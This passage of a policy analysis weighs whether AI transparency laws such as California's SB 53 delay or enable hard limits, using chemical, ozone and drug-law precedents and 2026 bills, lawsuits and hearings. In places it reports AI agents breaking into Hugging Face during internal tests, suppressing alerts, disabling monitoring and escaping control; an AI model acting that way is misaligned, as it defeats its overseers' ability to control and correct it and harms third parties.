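In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that included the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes factories publish how much of each listed chemical they release. The inventory doesn't limit those releases, so even a terrible event does not guarantee a strict law.

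Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that drop probably came from other regulations, factory closures and changes in how companies estimated their emissions. The government has since added chemicals and industries to the inventory, but factories may still release any amount that other laws allow, as long as they report it.

Still, the inventory's data helped to strengthen a different law within four years, although the disclosure rule itself stayed the same. The first national figures, published in 1989, showed that factories were putting about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Supporters of tighter air pollution rules used these figures in Congress, which in 1990 ordered the EPA to set standards for sources of 189 hazardous air pollutants. Under the previous law, the agency had regulated only seven such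 pollutants in 20 years.

### When each theory held

We cannot tell from these six cases how often weak rules lead to strict ones. The cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, and historians are less likely to write about a weak rule that stayed weak. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Ozone negotiators had an alarming discovery, a cooperative manufacturer and a date for their next meeting, and any of these might have been enough to speed up the negotiations.

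Still, in these cases, weak rules led to strict ones fastest when officials could tighten them without starting over. The FDA could act on trans fat under a law it already had, and governments had planned their next ozone talks before they left Vienna. The drug laws offered no such option, so reformers waited decades until a disaster prompted Congress to act.

Strict rules also passed more easily when they had become cheap for industry, or even profitable. Labels had led food companies to replace trans fat, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. Companies whose chemicals were exempt had no similar reason to support reform until state laws made the old system inconvenient for them too.

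Weak laws were hardest to replace with strict ones when they protected existing products and made officials prove that each one was dangerous. The 1976 chemicals law did both, and each failed attempt to restrict a chemical made the next look less worthwhile. A disclosure law without those features need not block stricter rules. Toxic release figures were already being published when Congress passed stricter rules in 1990. But publishing the figures did not limit emissions, and reformers still had to win a separate vote in Congress.

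## Have the transparency laws made limits on AI harder to adopt?

Since Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, no American legislature has enacted a lasting hard limit on frontier models, and New York has deleted its own. New York's decision seems to support the view that transparency laws make limits harder to adopt. In California, transparency seems more like a step toward limits, because officials there have moved from collecting safety reports to proposing caps on research compute. But the AI break-ins of 2026 may have done more than SB 53 to prompt those proposals.

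### What each theory predicts

If SB 53 has made limits harder to adopt, later laws would likely copy its disclosure duties and leave limits out. Opponents of stricter bills would argue that existing law is enough, and Congress would be tempted to bar states from requiring more than SB 53 does. If SB 53 has instead made limits easier to adopt, later bills would likely reuse its definitions, give more power to the agency that receives its reports, and draw on what companies disclosed.

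Both sets of predictions could come true. Other states might copy the template and stop there while California builds on it.

### Three states with one template

MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) suggested before the signing that SB 53 could become a template for other states. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might also be a blueprint for a future Congress. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had already closely copied SB 53, and neither state's law contains a hard limit.

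New York offers the best evidence that transparency laws have made limits on AI harder to adopt. Its legislature passed a ban on deploying dangerous models three months before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Hochul could then align New York's law with SB 53, drop the ban, and still have a law about as strict as any other state's.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul might have rejected her state's ban even without SB 53. Newsom vetoed a similar ban in 2024, when no state had a transparency law to use as an alternative. SB 53 therefore probably influenced what replaced New York's ban more than whether the ban survived.

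A state can copy the template and still make it stricter, as Illinois did by requiring yearly audits, but those audits did not bring Illinois any closer to setting a limit on AI. Developers can now meet all three laws with much the same paperwork, which gives them a reason to resist any state that proposes different requirements.

### Have opponents said that existing law is enough?

The main disputes of 2026 show little sign of this argument. Neither Senator Cruz's objections to Warner's bill nor David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends on SB 53 working well. The Reason Foundation comes closer when it argues for keeping California's law narrow, but it also accepts that the state may write better rules once it has more data.

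On 27 October 2026, a California Assembly committee questioned company executives and outside experts at a hearing on the outcomes of SB 53. Lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" set of new bills and asked the companies to help write them, rather than arguing that the law needed more time (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Earlier that month, Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, so at least one regulated company is not simply defending the existing law.

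This is still weak evidence against lock-in. No committee has yet heard Becker's bill, and companies usually make their detailed objections at that stage.

### Could Congress turn the template into a ceiling?

The transparency laws did not start the campaign to override state AI laws, which began before SB 53. In May 2025, when no state had a frontier AI law, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on most state AI regulation. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The transparency laws have, however, given Congress a text to copy.

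President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and called for a draft federal law that would override state rules. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so a state could still enact a compute cap, but it would risk a lawsuit and perhaps lose some broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The threat may have made a narrower law more attractive to her, but there is no direct evidence of this.

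In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy models.

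The draft's rules closely resemble SB 53's. They use the same revenue threshold, define a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures, and also require a published safety framework. The fines would be much larger, at up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

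Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current "floor" into a "federal ceiling". He is almost certainly right about compute caps. The table applies the draft's wording to the kinds of limits that states have considered or might consider, though a court could read that wording differently.

| State rule | Would the draft block it? |
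|---|---|
| A cap on the compute in a training run | Almost certainly, because training is development |
| Becker's cap on the share of compute for research | Almost certainly |
| A delay before a company uses a new model in its own AI research | Unclear, because this is both use and development |
| A ban on releasing dangerous models, like New York's original one | Probably not, because release is deployment |
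| A ban on a harmful use | No |
| A local vote against a data centre | Probably not, because planning rules do not specifically regulate models |

States would thus keep some power over released models but lose most of their power over what happens before release. The July intrusion happened at that stage, during a company's internal tests.

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be 125 times as big when the three-year bar expired. The expiry date still matters because it would make Congress revisit the subject, whereas the chemicals law of 1976 had no such deadline and lasted forty years.

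Preemption can make the rules stricter. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have let federal officials block unsafe models. If they used that power, a state that lost its disclosure law would still have stricter rules overall. Congress has passed neither version.

### What Becker's bill takes from SB 53

The stepping-stone theory does best in California. Senator Becker's SB 27 would use much of what SB 53 set up.

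| | SB 53 | Becker's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, which Becker described as the five fastest-moving laboratories |
| Regular reports | A yearly framework review, a report with each new model, and a confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Public monthly reports on how the company divides its compute |
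| Outside checks | None | Independent evaluators verify the monthly reports |
| Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Could cap research compute and require a minimum share for reducing risks |
| Models used inside the company | Developer summarises the risks for the state | The office could delay or limit their use |
| Keeping the rules current | Another department recommends changes to the legislature each year | The office reviews its limits every quarter |

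The most important part of SB 53 that Becker's bill reuses is the agency. The Office of Emergency Services mostly receives documents under SB 53, but Becker's bill would let it restrict a company's research. Wiener had to drop a new state division for frontier models from SB 1047 in 2024, whereas Becker can give the job to an office that already handles reports from the same companies. The office is also gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined it, according to the list of contributors that Ziosi and the Carnegie team published. It would still need far more than one researcher to cap the compute of five companies.

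SB 53's definitions carry over to the bill less clearly. Data Governance Signal describes the bill's targets as "large frontier AI developers", which is almost the term SB 53 uses. But officials could not identify the five companies moving fastest from SB 53's thresholds alone, so they would need some measure of speed.

SB 53's reports would only partly help officials set a limit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the report accompanying each new model covers matters such as its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The report does not have to show how the company divides its computing power, so officials could not use it to decide whether a cap should be 20 percent or 50 percent. Becker's monthly reports would supply that information. SB 53's confidential risk summaries might help more with the findings the office would need to make before it imposed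 a limit, since evidence about internal models could support them.

Newsom's November proposals also build on the existing law. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), they would expand its incident reporting and add independent testing during training, along with powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a "floor, not a ceiling".

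The California governor's office (2025) listed SB 53's yearly review among the law's main features. The review resembles the scheduled talks that helped to tighten the ozone treaty, but it produces only advice. The first recommendations were due on 1 January 2027, and Becker introduced his bill before then, so the review cannot have prompted it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July intrusion, which his office considers "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Both kinds of claim long predate SB 53.

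Bonta had a good reason to use the older laws, which allow a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. SB 53 lets him seek fines, but it provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers. The fines he wants are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities he sued, the total would be $400,000. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

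SB 53 did not prevent this suit, because it leaves other legal remedies intact. That counts against a strong version of lock-in, in which a weak law crowds out everything stricter. OpenAI could still revive the theory by arguing in court that a company that met its duties under SB 53 cannot be a public nuisance. In public, it has so far said instead that every major laboratory has the same problem and that the state had apparently singled it out, as a spokesman told Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

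Three weeks later, Bonta sponsored Becker's bill and presented it as a response to the problems described in the lawsuit. Focal News reports that he also said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53. The bill would let the state restrict several companies before an incident, whereas a lawsuit can change one company's behaviour afterwards. Bonta therefore seems to have asked for more power because of his experience enforcing existing law, much as the FDA did in 1933.

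### Has anyone used the disclosures to argue for a limit?

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws, but there is no clear example of anyone using a disclosure it required to argue for a hard limit. According to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents of lost control that it acknowledged to investigators. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September.

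Many of the other incidents may not have been reportable. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though it also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The public cannot request the incident reports, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, so campaigners had no state incident data to cite in 2026.

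Company publications have been more useful to the state. Bonta's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's November finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both are strong arguments for outside control. But Boone does not connect either publication to SB 53, and OpenAI had published safety research for years before the law.

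In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, which OpenAI disputed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). An accusation like this can hold a company to its duties under the law, but it does not by itself show that those duties are too weak.

The October hearing was probably more important. SB 53 gave legislators a reason to ask how the law was working and to question executives about models that had escaped control. The law may have helped the case for limits mainly by drawing this kind of attention, since the evidence came from elsewhere.

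Ziosi and the Carnegie team support SB 53's approach, which makes their criticisms more persuasive. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, so readers may want to discount the team's confidence in company expertise.

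The team also describes a less obvious form of lock-in. California is now deciding which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports deserve urgent attention. The team expects these choices to shape how the state manages risks for years. If officials accept a vague framework in the first year, companies will probably plan to submit vague ones later, and a demand for more detail will look like a new burden.

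### Does disclosure make risky development look acceptable?

Critics worry that disclosure laws give dangerous work a kind of official approval. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the October hearing, said it was not acceptable to let companies put models "into the wild" and then live with the consequences, which is roughly what a disclosure duty permits. A 2025 analysis by her committee, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

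A company with poor safeguards could therefore publish an honest framework, follow it, and advertise that it complies with California's AI safety law. Patent-medicine sellers did something similar when they printed guarantees under the 1906 drug law. Bonta makes a related accusation in calling OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, but he thinks the company broke the promises in question.

The polls of September 2026 show no sign that public concern about AI levelled off or fell after the transparency laws passed, as it should have if the laws had reassured people. Disclosure might still have kept people from becoming even more worried, but it did not remove the demand for stricter rules.

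Published promises can also hurt the company that makes them. A customer or prosecutor can compare a written framework with what the company did, whereas deception is much harder to prove against a company that never promised anything.

### Amodei's argument that transparency had done its job

Dario Amodei gave the clearest statement of the stepping-stone theory in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would give the public a better view of the risks and "preserve optionality" (keep stricter choices available) until lawmakers knew what to target.

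By June, he thought that time had come. He wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft and require outside tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

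His argument supports the theory in one respect. Lock-in predicts that a company that has adapted to a weak rule will defend it, but Anthropic helped pass the weak rules and then asked for stronger ones. He has an obvious interest in describing the earlier laws as preparation, since his company lobbied for them. His proposal also stops well short of a compute cap. He warned against going further than the evidence supports, but thought that more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material.

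The evidence he cites for changing his mind, though, is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills convinced him that the risks had arrived. Anthropic would have discovered those skills without SB 53, so the evidence did not come from the laws. Disclosure was supposed to reveal the danger so that legislators could respond, but in this case a company learned about the danger from its own product.

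Even if transparency did keep stricter options open, waiting to adopt them had a drawback. Amodei worried that the policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology. Disclosure rules that take several years to lead to stricter limits might be good enough for food labels but still too slow for AI.

### Would the same bills have appeared anyway?

The 2026 bills came after both the transparency laws and several alarming events, so anyone crediting SB 53 with the bills would have to show that it changed what legislators could do or wanted to do.

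Legislators have proposed hard limits on AI in places that had no transparency law. Sanders introduced his superintelligence ban, described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), when Congress had passed no such law. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing in September 2025, before SB 53 could have had any effect. California considered SB 1047 before any transparency law existed.

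State prosecutors reacted to the July intrusion in much the same way. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states. Only three states have frontier AI laws, so at least twelve members of the coalition had none, yet the coalition demanded transparency and accountability and did not ask for a limit. California, which already had a disclosure law, went on to propose limits. That difference fits the stepping-stone theory, although California is also home to most of the companies and had tried to ban dangerous releases before.

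Newsom is another useful comparison because he has been governor throughout. He vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, then signed SB 53, and later revived the shutdown idea in his September 2026 order. But *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents, and the timing supports this. Newsom proposed no shutdown power for almost a year after SB 53 became law, then acted about two months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion.

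Other events added to the pressure. Alarm grew in Washington in September after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned partly because of the dangers his colleagues believed they were creating (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Days before California's session opened, the National Security Agency warned that AI could threaten some forms of encryption, and Focal News says this added urgency to the bills. The language also came partly from the industry. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) refers to Becker's "speed limits", a phrase Amodei had used the month before.

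The intrusion would probably have become public even without SB 53. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI announced its agents' role ten days after they broke in. The law's 15-day reporting deadline may have encouraged that announcement, but OpenAI also had strong reasons to speak before Hugging Face did.

Most likely, the incidents created the demand for limits and SB 53 influenced the form of California's response. Without SB 53, Becker or someone else would probably still have introduced a bill to slow self-improving AI. That bill would have needed to create or choose an agency, define its targets from scratch, and persuade companies to report to the state for the first time.

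### Proposing a limit and enacting one

The transparency laws could be locked in even as the number of proposed limits rises, because a single legislator can introduce a bill that almost nobody supports. Lock-in would take effect later, when committees and governors decide which limits to keep.

Strict AI rules have a poor record of becoming law. SB 1047 was vetoed, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their strictest provisions. But the veto and most of the cuts came before any transparency law took effect, so they show that strict rules are hard to pass, not that transparency laws made them harder to pass.

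The European Union enacted a ban on nudification apps in 2026. The EU had an advantage over California because its AI Act already listed banned practices, and legislators could add one more. California's SB 53 has no such list, so a legislator who wants to add a limit has to create a new kind of rule, even if the definitions and the agency are already in place.

Becker's bill will be a better test because it contains both a reporting rule and a cap. Legislators could pass the monthly reports and remove the cap, as they have removed strict provisions before. If supporters of that change argued that the state should study the reports before limiting anyone, they would be using disclosure to delay a limit, as the lock-in theory predicts. If the cap survived because the Office of Emergency Services could already show that it understood the companies' reports, SB 53 would have helped preserve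 it.
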